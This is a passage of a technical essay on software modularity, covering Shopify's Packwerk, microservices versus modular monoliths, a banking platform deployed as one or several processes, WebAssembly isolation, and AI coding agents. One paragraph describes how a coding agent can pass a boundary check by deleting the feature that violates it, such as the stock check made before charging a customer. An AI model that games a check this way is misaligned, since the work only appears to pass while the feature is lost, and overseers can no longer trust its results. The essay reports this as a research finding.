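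The checkouts component had a different problem. It contained both the code that lets customers pay and the pages where merchants change their checkout settings. A customer who is paying needs none of the settings pages, but to load the payment code alone, developers would have to separate it from the rest of the component. As a compromise, Shopify's teams still own components named after business areas, but each component may contain several packages, divided according to which code works together when the program runs.

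Lewis and Fowler recommend dividing software by area of business, and grzesiek and fabiopitino plan to align GitLab's modules with the structure of its product. Shopify's experience suggests that such a division is good for deciding who looks after which code, but a poor guide to which code depends on which. A network wouldn't have corrected the mistake, because if Shopify had turned the billing package into a separate service, the program would have had to query that service about fraud on every request.

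### A package with no violations

In theory, a package with no violations should run with only its declared dependencies, provided that they have no violations either. Shopify tested this on its Platform component, which should have been the easiest case. Platform holds low-level code that all the other components use, so it belongs at the base of the dependency graph and should depend on nothing.

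Platform was far from independent, so the team created a new package inside it called Platform Essentials. This package held the base classes for controllers and database-backed classes, along with infrastructure code that almost everything else needed. To remove its references to other packages, the team relied heavily on reversing dependencies, as the shop did with Stock's listener. This cleared the violations but often made the code harder to understand.

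When the team reached zero violations, it discovered a bug: Packwerk didn't clean up a package's todo file after developers had fixed everything in it. Hardly anyone had noticed, and Shopify concluded that it was probably the first user to work through a whole todo file, years after Packwerk's release. This suggests, though only indirectly, that companies were recording old violations much faster than they were fixing them.

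Then the team tried to start the program with only Platform Essentials loaded, and it failed. Packwerk looks for references to constants in code that Rails' standard loader handles, so it had missed several kinds of dependency:

- Start-up files. Rails runs initializers and environment files when a program starts. In the shop, an initializer might register Orders as a listener with Stock. Stock's own code never mentions Orders, so Packwerk finds no violation in it. But if developers start the program with only Stock, the initializer still runs, looks for Orders and crashes. Shopify fixed such cases by moving start-up code into the engines it belonged to, so that it no longer ran when the base package started alone.
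- Code loaded in other ways. If a file that enters the program through an explicit `require` line is missing when the package runs alone, Ruby stops with an error about an unknown name.
- Names that the program builds while running, which don't appear in its code.
- Files that contain no trackable constants. These include routes, which connect web addresses to controllers, and fixtures, which are sample records for tests. A Stock test might use a sample order, for example, and fail when the orders table isn't there.

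After fixing the start-up problems, the team ran the package's tests without the rest of the program. This revealed more dependencies, because a program can start without running most of its code. Once the tests passed, Shopify was reasonably confident that the package was independent. It made the isolated test run a permanent check, so that a change that breaks the isolation fails before release.

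The work took Shopify many months, although the package should have had no dependencies and was only a small part of what Parnas calls level 0. Components higher in the graph would take longer to isolate, because developers would also have to isolate everything those components use.

Zero reported violations are therefore weak evidence of a real boundary in a large Rails program. Checkers for other languages also miss dependencies. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a benchmark in which ten checkers reported an average of 77% of the dependencies in test code. A Java team would probably find fewer surprises than Shopify did, since the compiler rejects undeclared dependencies between modules. But start-up files and shared test data can tie modules together in any language, so an isolation test is worth running in Java too.

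### Uchitelle's argument that the causes are human

About eight months after Packwerk's developers described this effort, the rest of the program was much the same. Uchitelle said it had over 90 todo files and nobody was making a concerted effort to clear them. Shopify didn't track whether the number of dependencies was falling, and had found that strict enforcement caused developers a lot of friction. The one isolated component had no product function, so Shopify had no reason to deploy it separately. Uchitelle didn't know of any company that had isolated part of a Rails monolith and deployed it separately while keeping it in the same codebase.

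She also described what developers do to satisfy a checker. Suppose Orders has loaded 40 items from the database and Billing needs to know how each is taxed. Orders passes 40 identifiers instead of the items, and Billing loads the same items again. Packwerk reports no violation, but the second load is unnecessary and the code is harder to follow. Uchitelle calls this "primitive obsession", because developers pass primitive values such as numbers where an object would do.

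Separate services often exchange identifiers too, because they can't share objects in memory, and their second lookup may also involve a network call. So this habit isn't a reason to prefer microservices. But developers who pass identifiers can remove a violation without removing the dependency, since Billing still needs those items.

Other workarounds have similar effects. Some developers copy code from one package to another, which leaves two versions that may diverge. Others break a dependency cycle by having one package call another through a web interface, although both run in the same program. Some teams create a new package for every concept. Some also refuse to fix code in packages they don't own, or resist changes to their own, even when the best solution involves more than one package.

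Uchitelle traces all this to how companies treat their developers. A growing company is under pressure to release features, so developers add new code to whatever already exists and postpone repairs. The company hires more people to speed up, but doesn't teach them to design a Rails application. It promotes those who release features and overlooks those who do maintenance. Managers want to know whom to blame for failures, and teams start guarding their code to prove that they weren't at fault, which she says she saw at GitHub. A checker changes none of these incentives. She thinks Shopify would have had the same problems with microservices.

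Uchitelle's account of the incentives is plausible, and she has first-hand experience of three of the oldest large Rails applications, at 37signals, GitHub and Shopify. But her conclusion that architecture can't solve such problems goes further than her evidence. Shopify found it easier to route errors and share out Rails upgrades once each component had a team. Uchitelle grants that finding an owner becomes somewhat easier, but replies that owners still won't do the work if the company rewards something else. Modules can therefore help with such problems, though they aren't enough to solve them.

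She doesn't reject modules either, and would isolate functions that are already fairly separate, such as the tools staff use to look up customer accounts. But she advises starting with as few packages as possible, and she considers a few hundred thousand lines of code still too early to modularise.

Packwerk's developers now defend the tool on narrower grounds. Shopify had discussed removing it, but found it valuable for "holding the line" against new dependencies at the base layer. Its list of violations also helped to divide up the work of isolating a package. By this defence, Packwerk is useful if it rejects new bad references where everyone agrees that none belong, even if developers don't clear 90 todo files.

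That claim is reasonable and fits the rest of Shopify's experience. The business components' todo files kept growing because developers could record new violations, and because many of those violations came from a graph that didn't match the code. At the base layer, the correct graph was obvious, and an isolation test backed up the checker. A checker seems to work best for preserving a boundary that developers have already established.

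### Whether a network does better

Supporters of microservices could take Shopify's difficulties as proof that boundaries hold only across a network. Lewis and Fowler couldn't yet test the belief that services decay less than modules in a monolith. Researchers have since measured how independent deployed services remain, mainly by looking for services that share databases or change together.

*No Free Lunch* (Xiang, Peng and colleagues, 2021) surveyed practitioners about 51 microservice systems. In 14 of the systems, services shared no database. In 30, some services shared one, and the other 7 had a centralised database. A network therefore didn't fully separate the data in 37 systems, or 73%. The most common explanation, from 13 respondents, was that the business logic was too tightly coupled to divide. Another 8 said that sharing made it easier to synchronise data or combine it in queries.

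These numbers don't show how many boundaries were broken, because two services can share a database without touching each other's tables. *Insights on Microservice Architecture Through the Eyes of Industry Practitioners* (Nogueira, Felizardo and colleagues, 2024) measures this more directly. Of the 53 microservice users in its survey, 31 (58%) said each service had its own database, and 18 (34%) said several services managed the same tables. In those 18 cases, changing a table may mean changing several services, as when the shop's Billing service reads Stock's table.

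Neither sample represents the industry, because both teams recruited partly through social media and 77% of the people in the later survey worked in Brazil. Still, shared data was common in both samples, even though microservice developers generally advise against it.

Shared databases don't necessarily stop teams from working separately. In the survey by Xiang and colleagues, 88% of the 51 respondents were satisfied with how well teams could develop and deploy services in parallel. Only six were dissatisfied, so at least 31 of the 37 systems with shared databases had satisfied respondents. Respondents were often architects or technical leaders, so they may have rated their own systems generously. Their answers still suggest that a boundary can be useful even with a gap as serious as a shared database.

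Another way to measure coupling is to look at what developers change at the same time. Amoroso d'Aragona, Lenarduzzi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Empirical Evidence of Microservice Logical Coupling*, report that their earlier analysis of 145 open-source microservice projects found that this kind of coupling tends to increase over time. That would count against the belief that services resist decay, but the measure itself may have produced some of the increase. The analysis counted two services as coupled if developers had changed them together more than five times in the project's history, so a pair that passed this threshold remained coupled from then on.

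The same researchers proposed a better measure, which uses a sliding window of days. Suppose the shop's developers change Billing on days 1, 2, 3 and 5, and Stock on days 1, 2, 4 and 6. With a window of three days, the calculation goes as follows:

| Days in the window | Days on which both changed | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1 and 2 | 2/3 |
| 2–4 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 3–5 | None | 0 |
| 4–6 | None | 0 |

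The value can fall when developers separate two services. The calculation skips days on which neither service changed, so a quiet week doesn't make the services look independent. The value can still mislead if developers commit their work rarely, because unrelated changes then land on the same day, or if someone reformats the whole codebase. Amoroso d'Aragona and colleagues published this as a study plan, before they had results. The measure would work equally well on the modules of a monolith, so it could support a direct comparison between the two designs.

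Services in open-source projects often don't have separate teams either. *One Microservice per Developer* (2023) found that only 2 of 38 projects always kept each developer to a single service. But in 53% of the projects, the median number of times a developer returned to a service after moving to another was zero, so developers there often moved on rather than working on several services at once. This finding may not apply to companies, which assign people to teams more firmly than open-source projects do.

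None of these studies compares similar systems with and without a network, so they can't establish which boundaries last longer. They do show that separate deployment often leaves the data coupled. On the isolation test, a separately deployed service can at least start without the other services' code, which took Shopify months to achieve for one package. But a Billing service that reads Stock's table still depends on Stock, even if it can start alone.

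A case study suggests that some of the benefit comes from dividing the code, before any network is involved. *Incidents During Microservice Decomposition* (2025) describes a company that split up a monolith and eventually had fewer incidents. The paper judges from experience that the most significant factor was refactoring the monolith into modules, which helped developers understand the business and improve slow code and queries. The data can't isolate the cause, because the number of developers changed over the period, COVID vaccination and testing put the system under heavy load in 2021, and the company later changed how it reported incidents.

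### How structure erodes inside one program

Erosion is researchers' term for a program's gradual drift from its intended structure. They often measure it by counting architectural smells, which are patterns in the dependency graph, such as cycles, that tend to cause trouble. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) summarises two long-term studies. One found that smells persist, compound and resist removal, and the other confirmed this across 485 releases of 14 open-source systems.

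Teams don't always fix the violations they detect. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which developers had removed fewer than half of the detected violations after four months. The architects often changed their model of the system instead of the code. This is sometimes justified, as it was when Shopify changed its model for the billing settings class because the model had been wrong.

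Developers sometimes override module boundaries that the language enforces when they need code that a module hides, much as microservice developers read each other's database tables. *Embedding Software Intent* (2025) cites an analysis of 4,079 GitHub issues about Java's module system, which found many such cases. Developers file issues when something goes wrong, so the analysis can't measure what share of boundaries fail.

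### AI coding agents and module boundaries

AI coding agents, language models that edit files and run commands with little supervision, could speed up the erosion of module boundaries. An agent starts each session with no memory of the project. Developers therefore write context files, such as AGENTS.md, which the agent loads at the start. Some of these files contain rules about which parts of the program may import which others.

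Such rules are declared boundaries, and the code breaks many of them from the beginning. Ghimire and Damian collected 184 rules from 115 open-source projects and compared them with the code. They confirmed that the code already broke 33 (18%) on the day developers wrote them. In 26 of those cases, all the offending imports were older than the project's first context file. One rule barred agents from importing a certain library in business code that already contained 107 such imports. The developers seem to have described the structure they wanted, but an agent that reads both the file and the code gets contradictory guidance.

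Rules that held at the start mostly continued to hold. The researchers' checker flagged 51 rules as broken from the start, including 18 that human reviewers didn't confirm. Of the 133 rules it hadn't flagged, it reported only 4 as broken later. But it missed some violations, because the researchers examined 40 rules that had appeared intact and found that 5 had been broken. Context files are also fairly new, so the study couldn't observe the slow decay that Lewis and Fowler described.

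Ghimire and Damian also compared how often commits (saved sets of changes) broke the rules with and without help from agents. Among the later commits, 5 of the 1,728 that agents had helped with added a confirmed violation (0.29%), as did 9 of the 5,752 others (0.16%). With only 14 violations in total, the difference could easily be chance. Within projects, the estimated odds of a violation were 2.6 times as high for agent-assisted commits, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 10.2. The researchers estimate that a firm answer would take about 54,000 commits.

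Larsen and Moghaddam looked at smells instead of written rules. They followed 74 Java projects that had adopted coding agents and 77 similar projects that hadn't, from six months before adoption to six months after. Compared with the control group, the adopters' code grew by an extra 12.8% and their number of smells by an extra 1.1%. The confidence interval for smells was about −8% to +11%, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. Smells per line of code fell by 6.7%, but only because there was more code.

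An earlier study of 806 projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor found a 41% increase in code complexity. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complicated code inside modules while respecting the boundaries between them, though nobody has tested this. Their study covers only six months in established projects. It also leaves out 24 projects that the analysis tool couldn't process, mostly among the largest, where boundaries matter most. Counting smells can also miss broken rules. If Billing uses a private class in Stock, this creates no cycle, so the count may not change.

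Coding agents may put code in the wrong module. *ContextCov* (2026), which describes a tool that turns context files into automatic checks, gives an example from the code editor VS Code. An agent adding a function to tidy up file paths may put it next to the code that calls it, even if the project's rules require such utilities to go in a lower layer. A check of the dependency graph can catch misplaced code, cycles and imports that cross layers, but it can't determine whether a piece of code fits a module's purpose. For rules about purpose, ContextCov gets an opinion from a language model and issues a warning.

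Checkers may be more useful to agents than to people in one respect, because an agent can start fixing a violation as soon as it gets the report. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tests three models of different sizes on repairing rule violations, with and without findings from an external checker, and reports that the findings let cheaper agents make the repairs. It also examines how an agent can cheat the check by deleting the feature that contains the violation. In the shop, an agent told that Billing may not use `Stock::Count` could delete the line that checks the stock before charging a customer. Packwerk would then pass, and only a test that tries to buy a sold-out item would fail.

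## What running in one process saves and what it puts at risk

Even if a program's modules stay separate, running it in one process or several affects its speed, its cost and how much of it stops working after a crash. These effects are hard to measure because companies rarely run the same code both ways. Google did so when it tested Service Weaver, but with a small demonstration app for an online shop. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform*, a single-author preprint by Tomisin Fagbola, compares the two approaches using a real banking system.

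### One banking system in two editions

The system keeps accounts and balances for several institutions, each a tenant, meaning a customer whose data must stay separate from everyone else's. Five services answer requests from outside: customers, channels (such as mobile apps), transactions, accounts and users. Three workers process messages from queues, and a scheduler starts jobs such as the end-of-day calculations. All nine run as separate tasks on Fargate, an AWS service that charges for the processor share and memory each task reserves, whether or not the task uses them. In small installations most of that capacity was idle, and some customers wanted fewer components.

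The developers therefore built a second edition with three host programs. One contains the five services that answer requests, one contains the three workers, and one contains the scheduler. They kept the hosts separate so that releasing new request-handling code wouldn't kill a long end-of-day run.

They left the services' code where it was, in its original repositories:

1. A developer or build server places copies of the repositories side by side.
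2. The request host's project file points to each service's project, so the build includes the services' own code.
3. Each service has a procedure that sets up what it needs. When the host starts, it calls this procedure for every module on an explicit list.
4. The host itself sets up whatever a process should have only once, such as logging, authentication and database access.

The company still ships the nine-task edition, and a correction to a service reaches both editions. When the accounts service grew from 282 operations (kinds of request it can handle) to 288, the new ones appeared in both without any change to the host's code.

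The request host isn't a strict modular monolith. No tool checks the direction of dependencies, and nothing stops one module's code from using another's services. The modules also reach a single database through a shared library. But all this is true of the code in both editions, so they have the same logical boundaries and differ only in their physical ones.

### Faults that appeared when services shared a process

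Code that has always run alone may assume it has the process to itself. In the banking system, the compiler couldn't detect such assumptions, and some of the resulting faults produced no error. Code can also depend on the rest of its program, as Shopify found when it tried to start one package by itself.

The build copied all five services' settings files to the same place, so the whole host silently used the users service's settings, including its token-signing secret. The host now loads every module's files in a declared order, but the settings still share one flat list of names, so if two modules give the same setting different values, the later module's value applies to both. Modules have conflicting values for 12 settings in the test environment and 10 in production, including where to send notifications and which cloud account receives end-of-day messages. The host logs these conflicts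 when it starts, but it can't yet give each module its own value.

Libraries caused another problem, because the process can load only one version of each. The developers once chose the latest version of a library for documenting interfaces. Everything compiled, but the host crashed at startup because existing compiled code needed a much older version. They now use the newest version that works with all the compiled code. An earlier version of Fagbola's report listed a security flaw, rated high, that they had to leave in place because the next major version of the affected library was too new for some of the modules.

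The workers had a similar conflict because each read the name of its queue from the same setting. This worked while each had its own process. In a shared process, all three would have read from one queue and thrown away each other's messages without logging it.

The most serious fault was that the first version of the host didn't separate the institutions' data. The shared library limits database queries to one tenant only if earlier code has recorded which tenant the request belongs to. The host didn't run that code, but requests still succeeded.

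The developers used these discoveries to write checks that stop a host from starting. The request host won't start if two modules use the same address prefix, if a module doesn't specify the code that records the tenant, or if one module's permission check applies to another module's operations. The worker host won't start if two workers have the same queue. Separate services avoid most of these conflicts because each has its own settings, libraries and process.

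### Sixteen deliberate faults

Fagbola tested the checks by adding 16 faults, one at a time. The edition's own checks caught ten. These include the start-up checks, scripts that look for mismatched library versions and lost corrections, and a script that compares the host's operations with those of the separate services. The remaining six faults went through behavioural tests, which sent requests to the running system and compared the results with those of an undamaged copy. These tests caught five of the six.

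| Fault that passed the edition's checks | Why it passed | What the behavioural tests found |
|---|---|---|
| The transactions module no longer declares its permission check | The start-up check covers only what a module declares | One read request succeeded for a user who had no role |
| The host names the code that records one module's tenant but doesn't run it | The start-up check looks only for the name | Every payment failed |
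| Two steps in handling a request are in the wrong order | Both steps are present | Requests without a tenant caused a server error instead of a refusal |
| The host expects login tokens meant for a different recipient | The setting has a value | The host refused every request |
| The host connects to the wrong database | A database answers | Permission checks and approvals failed |
| Users can authorise a transaction whatever its status | The services' logic has changed, which no check covers | Nothing |

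The relevant test missed the last fault because it tried to authorise a transaction twice, and the program still rejected the second attempt. The fault could have occurred just as easily in a separate service.

These counts don't give a general detection rate, because Fagbola chose the faults and wrote the behavioural tests. The checks mostly caught the kinds of fault they were written for. One script needed repair before the experiment because it worked only on Windows. On Linux, it reported all 18 corrections missing from an intact copy of the code. The misses still show that a start-up check can confirm that the parts of a host are present, but testing whether they work together requires sending requests.

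### Equal results with less hardware

For the main comparison, Fagbola built both editions from the same versions of the code and ran them on one 10-core machine, with substitutes for the AWS services. A controller limited each task to the processor share it would have on Fargate. The first controller let a task limited to one core use 1.62 cores, so Fagbola discarded those timings and reran the tests.

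The composed host offered all 844 operations of the five services. To test whether the two editions also behaved alike, Fagbola ran 47 cases that set up a small bank and then posted, rejected and reversed payments, including 20 simultaneous withdrawals from one account. Every case had the same outcome in both editions, in all six runs of each. The ledgers matched to the cent, including the balances before and after every entry.

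Fagbola also sent 231 kinds of read request as five different users, and the editions gave matching responses to 230. The one mismatch came from the substitute for AWS's load balancer, which redirected an address that lacked a final slash. Because two editions can agree and both be wrong, eleven further tests checked that tenants couldn't reach each other's accounts and that users needed the right permissions, and both editions passed. The tests didn't cover the end-of-day run, bulk payments or work that arrives through queues.

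The table shows median results for 32 simultaneous clients, along with memory use and estimated cost.

| | Nine tasks | Three hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Read requests per second | 167 | 379 |
| Time within which 95% of reads finished | 789 ms | 135 ms |
| Payments per second | 12.4 | 24.2 |
| Peak memory, all tasks together | 2,071 MiB | 995 MiB |
| Reserved processor cores | 2.25 | 2.0 |
| Estimated compute cost per month | $81.09 | $72.08 |

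The three hosts handled 2.3 times as many reads as the separate services, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1 to 2.6. Most of the gain came from sharing the processor. Five of the 12 read requests in the speed test went to the accounts module. As a separate service, it had a quarter of a core and used all of it while the other services had capacity to spare. In the shared host, it could use any processor time the other modules left idle.

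By Fagbola's figures, the five separate services together used about 53% of one core during the reads, and the shared host used 96%. The host therefore used roughly 1.8 times as much processor time to answer 2.3 times as many requests, so each request took about a fifth less processor time. A company could get some of the same speed from separate services by reserving more processor time for the busy one, but it would have to pay for that time and know in advance which service would be busy.

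The memory saving comes more directly from sharing a process, since each separate task needs its own copy of the language runtime, the shared library and various caches.

Running in one process cut compute costs by 11% with the current task sizes. The saving rises to 24% if the company gives the accounts service the extra memory it needed under load and moves the scheduler to a smaller task. This is $9 to $20 a month for each copy of the platform, excluding the gateway, load balancer, databases and staff time, so it would matter mainly to a company that runs many copies.

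All these figures come from one platform and one machine. The test left out the network between tasks and the delays of real AWS services, so the ratios between the editions are more reliable than the absolute speeds. Other researchers can't easily repeat the work, because the platform's code is private and Fagbola hasn't published the scripts. Fagbola, of SuperSolutions Technology Limited, had access to the private code and a deployed system, but doesn't explain this connection to the product. Fagbola may have a stake in the new edition, although the paper reports several of its defects.

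### How far a crash spreads

In another test, eight clients posted payments continuously. After eight seconds, Fagbola killed the process handling them and started a replacement three seconds later. With three hosts, all five modules were unavailable for about 17 seconds. With nine tasks, the accounts and users services kept responding throughout, but payments stopped for about 58 seconds.

Sharing a process therefore meant that a crash stopped more of the system but interrupted payments for less time. The shorter interruption depends on the task sizes, because the separate transactions service had only a quarter of a core for restarting and catching up, and would probably have recovered faster with more. The wider effect of a crash comes from the design and would remain at any task size. Neither edition lost a confirmed payment, and the ledgers were correct after every crash. On AWS, both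 interruptions would last at least a minute longer, because the load balancer waits for two successful health checks before it uses a new task.

Fagbola suggests running a second copy of the request host, for about $36 a month. That would bring the three-host edition to $108, a third more than the nine tasks cost. Two copies at half the size would cost the same as one, and each would have enough memory for the host's peak use, but nobody has tested their speed. A second copy gives little protection against a request that crashes the program every time, because a client that retries may crash the other copy too.

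Separate processes don't contain every failure either. Fagbola froze the substitute AWS services for 45 seconds and attempted eight payments. All appeared to fail in both editions. The program locks an account while it sends a message to AWS, so one stuck call held up all the other payments to the same accounts. In every run, one of the payments that appeared to fail had actually gone through, the same uncertainty that arises in Orders when a reservation times out. The health checks reported no problem throughout.

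Limiting a failure inside one process can also hide it. By default, a .NET program stops if one of its background jobs fails. The request host includes a job that reads from a queue, so the developers configured the host to ignore such failures. The host now keeps answering requests when the job fails, but the staff may not notice that nothing is reading the queue.

### Other tests of one application built both ways

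Most comparisons of the two designs use applications built for testing, and their results conflict. *Monolithic vs. Microservice Architecture* (Blinowski, Ojdowska and Przybyłek, 2022) mentions one earlier experiment in which services performed 79% worse than a monolith on the same hardware, and another in which services reduced infrastructure costs by 13%.

Their own application has two functions. One looks up a city, and the other calculates a short route through 10,000 random points. On a single machine, the monolith answered more than twice as many city requests as the services did in C#, and 1.37 times as many in Java. It answered only slightly more route requests. The two services never call each other and use no database, so the difference came from the gateway that passes each request on to a service. This step can take about as long as looking up a city, but very little time compared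 with calculating a route.

In Microsoft's cloud, the monolith did better than services that cost about the same to run. Blinowski and colleagues got their highest speeds by running many copies of a service on powerful machines. However, they compared up to 20 copies of a service with a single copy of the monolith, and companies can run many copies of a monolith too, as Shopify does. The highest speeds therefore show the benefit of more machines but are weak evidence of which design uses them better.

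In *Is it Worth Migrating a Monolith to Microservices?*, Berry, Castelltort and colleagues (2024) make a stronger case for services. They tested a real application that marks students' exercises on Unix commands. In the original monolith, the main program started a marking script and waited for it to finish. The researchers moved marking into its own service, put a gateway in front, and left everything else together. They simulated up to 200 new users a second, far more than the application normally has.

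With one copy of each part, the new version accepted 94% of requests, compared with 53% for the monolith. But the monolith's figure rose to 70% when the researchers put a load balancer in front to hold requests until the program was ready. They attribute most of the new version's advantage to its gateway, which does the same job. Separating the marking service didn't solve the original problem at this stage, since over 95% of marking requests failed in both versions.

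The results became more interesting when Berry and colleagues added copies:

| Setup | Failed requests | Answered within 800 ms | Share of server memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolith, 8 copies | 0% | 97% | 1.34% |
| Services: 1 gateway, 4 for marking, 1 for the rest | 0% | 75% | 1.38% |
| Monolith, 12 copies | 0% | 98% | 1.76% |
| Services: 2 gateways, 4 for marking, 4 for the rest | 0% | 100% | 1.07% |

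Copying only the marking service stopped the failures but left a quarter of the requests slow, because the other parts became the bottleneck. After the researchers copied those too, the services did slightly better than 12 monoliths, using 7% less energy and about 1.4 GB of memory instead of 2.3 GB. This is good evidence for scaling parts separately when one function is much heavier than the rest. It also supports Shopify's approach of moving out a few unusual modules, since Berry and colleagues kept most of their monolith together.

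*An Empirical Comparison of Monolithic and Microservices Architectures for an E-Commerce Application* (Katole, 2026) also reports that services did better under load. It compares two versions of an online shop with a catalogue, orders and a cart. With 50 simulated users, the two versions performed almost equally. With 100, the services handled 5.4% more requests than the monolith, and 95% of their responses arrived within 40 ms, against 65 ms for the monolith. The median error rate was zero for the services and 0.69% for the monolith.

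That median does not reflect one bad run with 100 users, in which 1,256 cart requests to the services failed. The services had no errors in the other two runs. Between 311 and 409 order requests failed in each of the monolith's three runs, or at most about 1,130 in total, so the services had more failures overall.

The speed difference may come from database connections. Each service had its own connection pool, while the monolith's functions shared one, and Katole suggests that requests in the monolith may have had to wait for a connection. If all the pools were the same size, the services had three times as many connections, and a larger pool might have made the monolith as fast. The evidence is weak because each setup had only three one-minute runs on a single machine, and data accumulated in the database from run to run.

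These tests are easier to reconcile with Fagbola's when we look at what the modules shared. The bank benefited from sharing a processor because one module was busy while others were idle, whereas sharing a program hurt the marking application because slow requests held up quick ones. Neither effect depends much on the overhead of calls between modules, though cutting that overhead accounted for much of the saving in Google's test. The services tested by Blinowski and colleagues and by Berry and colleagues don't call each other directly.

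### Protecting a module's memory inside one process

A team that mainly wants to protect one module's memory from another may not need separate processes. In software fault isolation, a technique from 1993, a compiler or runtime restricts a module to its own region of the process's memory. *Gobi* (2019) argues that WebAssembly, a code format designed for browsers, is a practical basis for this. Compilers can translate languages such as C and Rust into WebAssembly. Separate processes remain the more common way to isolate modules, but messages between them can add significant overhead when the modules call each other often.

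Firefox uses this approach for some of the outside libraries that help it display web pages. For example, a flaw in an image-decoding library could otherwise let a malicious image take control of the program that displays the page. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer (Extended Version)* (2020) describes RLBox, a framework for sandboxing such libraries, and compares two ways of building the sandboxes. Isolation within the process made pages 3% slower to load and raised memory use by 25%, while separate processes made pages 13% slower to load and raised memory use by 18%. In both cases, memory use rose only while a page was loading. The version for everyday use in Firefox relies on WebAssembly.

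WebAssembly's component model extends the idea to modules with richer interfaces. According to *Write Once, Instrument Anywhere* (2026), components share no memory and exchange values such as text and lists by copying them. Suppose Stock and Orders are components, and Orders calls `available("mug")`:

1. Before the call, the runtime has already checked that both components agree on the types in the interface.
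2. It copies the word "mug" from Orders' memory into Stock's.
3. Stock runs in the same process, and the runtime copies its answer back.

The request doesn't cross a network, so it can't get lost and Orders needs no retries. But Stock receives only a copy, so the earlier problem with the basket comes back, and `reserve_all` would have to return the list of reserved items even within one process.

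The time a call takes depends partly on how much data the runtime has to copy. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), which uses components to separate the code and data of parties that don't trust each other, reports that a test with a 512 × 512 matrix took 5.4% longer than in native code. Much of the extra time came from passing data between components, which mattered less with larger inputs. The rest came from the sandbox, which has to check memory access. Two modules that exchange many short calls might slow down by a larger percentage.

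The next table shows what would happen in the shop if something went wrong in Stock.

| Failure in Stock | Ordinary modules in one process | Isolated memory in one process | Separate processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its code tries to write outside its own memory | In a language such as C, it may damage Billing's data or crash the shop | The runtime stops Stock, and the rest can continue if the program handles the error | At worst, Stock's process crashes |
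| It gets stuck in an endless loop | It may slow or block the other modules | The same, unless the runtime limits its running time | Other modules keep their processor share if each process has a quota |
| The operating system kills its process | The whole shop stops | The whole shop stops | Only Stock stops |
| It holds a database lock that Orders needs | Orders waits | Orders waits | Orders waits |
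| It returns a wrong count | Orders may sell missing goods | Orders may sell missing goods | Orders may sell missing goods |

Isolated memory would have prevented some of the banking system's problems but not others. Each component can contain its own versions of libraries, so one module's old code wouldn't keep the others from upgrading. The host can also limit a component to particular files and connections, so Billing couldn't use Stock's database connection, whereas an ordinary module in the same process might. But a component with permission to query the database can still return another institution's accounts if the code that records the tenant doesn't run.

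## One AI agent with separate skills, or several agents

Designers of AI systems also have to decide which parts to separate and which to keep together. When Drexler (2019) wrote *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, researchers studying very advanced AI had usually imagined a single agent pursuing its goals, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. Drexler started instead from how people produce AI systems and the tasks those systems perform. He proposed dividing very advanced AI into services that perform tasks, and called this alternative Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

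The services would include research and development, which is a collection of tasks that AI could automate. A set of services that can develop new services would then be as general as one all-purpose agent. In his 2019 workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler wrote that "automated service development is general intelligence". At EA Global in 2018, he described agents as useful products that are not central to this framework. Four years after the report, when GPT-4 was available, he still treated general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

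It's less clear whether the services have to run separately. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) summarises a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time. None of these limits determines where the service runs. A runtime can cap a module's running time and spending and check the form of its answer, even when other modules share its process. Divisions inside one system could therefore meet this definition. With language models, however, it also matters what each service can read.

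### Skills, agents and context windows

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the text it can use at one time, and every token it writes can depend on anything in that window. An agent is a language model running in a loop, with tools such as web search that an ordinary program operates for it.

A skill is a named set of instructions and tools that an agent loads when a task needs it. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) divides a skill into a description that the agent uses to choose the skill, instructions for carrying it out, and sometimes an external tool. The shop could answer customers' emails with one agent that has skills for orders, billing and stock, or with a separate agent for each.

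This looks like the choice between modules in one process and separate services, but each part of the comparison has a weakness.

| Software | AI system | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Module | Skill | A function call names the module it needs, but an agent picks a skill by reading descriptions and may pick the wrong one. Once loaded, a skill's instructions are visible to every later step. |
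| Process | Agent with its own context window | Several agents can run in one process, because a context window is only text that a program sends to a model. |
| Remote call | Message between agents | An RPC interface fixes what a message contains. An agent decides what to mention. |
| Encoding data for a network | Repeating text that several agents need | One agent also rereads its own history each time the program calls the model. |

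The second difference matters most. Developers can give each part of an AI system its own context window without giving it its own process or machine. An agent's context window is therefore more like a WebAssembly component, which has its own memory inside a shared process, than like a microservice.

### Four roles and one brief

Suppose a customer writes that a mug arrived broken. The shop divides the reply into four roles: work out what the customer wants, pick out the relevant facts, decide what to offer, and write the answer. How many tokens this takes depends on the arrangement. The example makes these assumptions:

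- All four roles need the same brief of 2,000 tokens, which contains the email, the order and the shop's rules. No role needs a tool.
- Each role has 200 tokens of instructions and writes 300 tokens.
- Each role also reads what the earlier roles wrote. A single agent that works in several calls keeps the earlier instructions in its window too.
- If a call begins with exactly the same text as an earlier call to the same model, the provider can reuse the processing it has already done. Each reused token counts as a tenth of a token.

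| Arrangement | Tokens read | Tokens written | Total without reuse | Total with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents, each starting with its own instructions | 10,600 | 1,200 | 11,800 | 11,800 |
| Four agents, each starting with the brief | 10,600 | 1,200 | 11,800 | 5,590 |
| One agent, four calls | 11,800 | 1,200 | 13,000 | 5,710 |
| One agent, one call | 2,800 | 1,200 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The four agents read 2,200, 2,500, 2,800 and 3,100 tokens. Without reuse, they read almost three times as many tokens in total as a single call. One agent that makes four calls reads even more, because it rereads the instructions of skills it has finished using. With reuse, four agents and one agent making four calls differ by only about 2%, as long as the four agents' prompts start with the shared brief. If each prompt starts with that agent's own instructions, the prompts differ from the first token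 and the provider can't reuse anything.

So most of the saving comes from doing the work in one call, which isn't always possible. If the agent has to check whether another mug is in stock, it must stop, wait for the tool's result and start a new call.

### Turning several agents into one

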